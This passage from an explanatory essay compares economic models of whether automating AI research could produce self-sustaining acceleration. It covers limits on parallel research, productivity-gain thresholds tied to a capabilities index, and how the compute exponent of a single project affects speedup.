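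capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *T* is training compute. With *T* at 10, improving the algorithms from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Improving them from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing until the company gets more compute. An observer who watched algorithms and compute grow together would see steady progress and have no warning of the stall.

A milder form of this seems quite likely, given the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Experiments that need less compute would then help a good deal at first but less later, as with AutomatedCorp's faster researchers.

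### A limit on how much research can happen at once

In all of these formulas, progress can go as fast as anyone likes if labour and compute both grow enough. Trammell thinks this is wrong, for the reason he illustrates with the robot factory. He proposes that effective research is the lesser of two quantities:

effective research = min(raw research inputs, parallel capacity)

Parallel capacity is the amount of research a company can usefully split up, do in parallel and recombine with its current tools. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents raises this capacity, and so would a simulator that let the factory's engineers test several changes at once.

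Suppose a company has 4,000 researchers and could make good use of at most 10,000. Replacing the 4,000 with 200,000 equally good AI researchers would raise effective research by a factor of 2.5, and doubling them to 400,000 would add nothing. Under Jones's equation with λ at 0.4, the step to 200,000 would instead make progress 4.8 times faster, and the doubling would add another 32%.

In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how quickly parallel capacity improves. If it keeps up with the growth in research inputs, the result is the same as in the conventional model. If it grows more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, though later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation could raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

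Trammell thinks that research has historically been limited more often by a lack of inputs than by how much work could be done in parallel. If so, historical data are little help in finding the parallel limit, because research rarely reached it. But if the data show that algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, there will be no explosion in his model either.

He expects automation to bring a large one-off increase in parallel capacity, because copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Automation could also speed up research without using more researchers at once, for example if each AI researcher became more intelligent. But copies of one model tend to share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and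 a Bohr.

Of these models, Trammell's comes closest to describing the limits on a single project because it includes the serial depth of experiments. He gives this as one of two reasons that parallel capacity is limited, the other being that researchers have to coordinate. A company that completely solved the coordination problem would still have to wait for its training runs. He estimates neither limit in his summary.

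The AI Futures Model, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, also accounts separately for the quality of AI researchers, under the name "research taste". Tadepalli classes the project's work with the models that build on Jones's equation, and Trammell says that no model used by economists or AI forecasters before his own included parallel capacity. If Trammell is right, the AI Futures Model may penalise parallel work, but it does not limit how much can usefully happen at once.

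### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to avoid choosing between these functions. Its authors include Trammell, Whitfill and Wu, so it isn't an independent check on their earlier work. They ask when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff, and find that it would if

return to research × *u* × *v* > 1

where *u* is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and *v* is how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient.

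They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put *v* at about 6.5, so *u* must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model that scores one point higher on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic 15% more productive.

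They estimate that the actual gain is 9% per point on the index. The estimate comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive, compared with roughly no gain in February 2025. Claude's score rose by 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, and 16 successive gains of 9% multiply to about four. On this estimate, AI progress isn't yet producing a self-sustaining acceleration.

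The authors think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and engineering is only part of research, so the true gain per point could be well below 9%. But 9% is an average over a period when the gain was probably rising. If it rose steadily from 2% to 16% per point, the average would still be 9%, and the latest models would already be over the threshold.

The 15% threshold is at least as uncertain. It is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, but the paper lists estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold. If the other assumptions stayed the same, the threshold would change as follows.

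| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency grows tenfold each year, a gain of 9% is enough. The two lowest estimates of efficiency growth cover only the initial training on text, at small and at frontier scale, while the tenfold estimate covers every stage of development. Research effort may also now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold unless algorithmic progress sped up too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

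Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion about the uncertainty using a different model, in which AI can do some research tasks and people have to do the rest. Making the AI researchers more efficient eventually stops helping, because the human tasks limit progress. Expanding the range of tasks that AI can do isn't enough either, because it spreads the same chips over more work. Progress accelerates by itself only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough, with a return greater than 1 on each.

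His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability. A self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations. It occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

Tadepalli deliberately leaves the compute for experiments out of his model and counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. A shortage of chips for experiments could therefore stop an acceleration that the model predicts, so the 49% is not the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration.

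The limit could also loosen if better AI pays for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include this economic feedback in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. They find that this still happens with bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. But six years is long enough to build many more chips, so the simulation doesn't show how fast a company could go with the chips it already has.

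### What the exponent of one project leaves open

None of the models of acceleration includes the compute exponent *a*, which describes the effect of moving chips between projects while total compute stays fixed. The models also hold total compute fixed, but they vary the amount of research labour and usually estimate how fast the whole company progresses.

Even a model that varied total compute would not measure how much faster a single project would go with more compute. In the constant-elasticity function with equal weights and ρ at −0.4, ten times the compute with the same labour makes research 2.4 times as fast, an apparent exponent of 0.39. But a company with ten times the chips can run more projects, so it could get this overall speedup whether the exponent for a single project was 0.1 or 0.9.

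The company with 20 projects shows that a low exponent isn't enough to tell whether automation would bring a large or small speedup. A low exponent doesn't imply that compute isn't what limits research, which would suggest a large speedup, or that research has to happen in sequence, which would suggest a small one. Suppose AI makes research labour practically unlimited, leaving aside the chips needed to run it.

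| Compute exponent of a project | Chips before automation | Chip time per result after automation | Throughput multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Always busy | Same as before | 1 |
| 0.3 | Always busy | A tenth | 10 |
| 0.3 | Busy a fifth of the time | Same as before | 5 |
| 0.9 | Always busy | Same as before | 1 |
| 0.9 | Always busy | A tenth | 10 |

If results are equally valuable and don't depend on one another, the last column is also the acceleration multiplier. The multiplier then depends on how many chips were idle and how much chip time AI researchers save. The exponent doesn't affect it, because the company can always keep its chips busy by running more projects.

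The exponent matters more when each project needs the result of the one before. Suppose all of a company's progress comes from a single chain of such projects, so each project gets all the company's chips, both before and after automation. With an exponent of 0.3, a project takes 4.5 months when people do the work and 1.6 months when AI does the human part 30 times as fast, a multiplier of 2.8. With an exponent of 0.9, the times are 3.4 months and about two weeks, a multiplier of 7.1.

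But if AI researchers also need only a tenth as many experiments in each project, the company with the lower exponent goes 18 times as fast as it did before automation. A low exponent severely limits the multiplier only if progress depends on a long chain of results and AI can't shorten the experiments behind them much.

Real research lies somewhere between a single chain and a set of independent projects, and nobody outside the companies knows where. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be much cheaper. Their answers would help show how well labour can replace compute across a company. Learning the compute exponent would require also asking them how much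 sooner their most important project would finish if it had everyone else's chips.
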